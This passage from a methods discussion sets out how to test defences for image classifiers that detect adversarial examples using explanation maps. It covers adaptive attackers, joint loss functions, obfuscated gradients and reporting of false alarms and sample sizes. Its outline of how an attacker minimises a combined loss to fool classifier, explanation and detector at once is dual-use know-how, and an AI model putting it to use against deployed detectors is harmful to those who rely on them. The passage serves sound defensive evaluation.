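Training the classifier, as Boopathy and colleagues do, can avoid this conflict because it can change what the classifier relies on. If the classifier's decision rests on the same pixels before and after a small change to the image, the map can be both stable and correct. The rank correlations only compare one map with another, so they can't show whether the decision still rests on the same pixels. The pixel-altering test that Heo and colleagues used would check this more directly.

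### What a sound test has to include

A defence has to be tested against an attacker who knows about it and tries to defeat it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that many detectors failed even against attackers who were unaware of them. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) states that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", because many earlier schemes already provide it. To test a detector based on explanations, the attacker should minimise a loss with terms for the wrong class, every explanation map and the detector's score.

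Testing a defence against one such attack isn't enough. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, using the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. Researchers should therefore try several loss functions, different weights for each goal, and repeated attempts on the same image. They should also report how many attempts the attacker made, because a detector that stops 97% of single attempts can fail when the attacker makes 25.

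If a defence hides the gradient, an attack can fail even though the classifier isn't robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes this problem. Boopathy and colleagues checked for two warning signs and found neither: a larger budget that doesn't help the attacker, and a single large step that works better than many small ones. If a detector contains a part without gradients, such as a random forest, the test should include a search that uses only the detector's outputs.

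Researchers should report detection rates with a false-alarm rate measured at the same settings. The defender has to fix these settings before the test and use them for every attack, which would have ruled out using a different β for each row of the AmI results. The images used to measure false alarms should include some with harmless changes, such as noise and compression, because real images often have them.

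Researchers should measure a joint attack's success by counting the images that meet all of its goals at once. If 95% of the altered images change the prediction, 80% keep the explanation map similar and 60% pass the detector, the share that does all three could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. Researchers should also test enough images. Increasing the sample from 200 images to 1,000 would reduce the margin of error around an accuracy of 27% from about 6 percentage points to less than 3.
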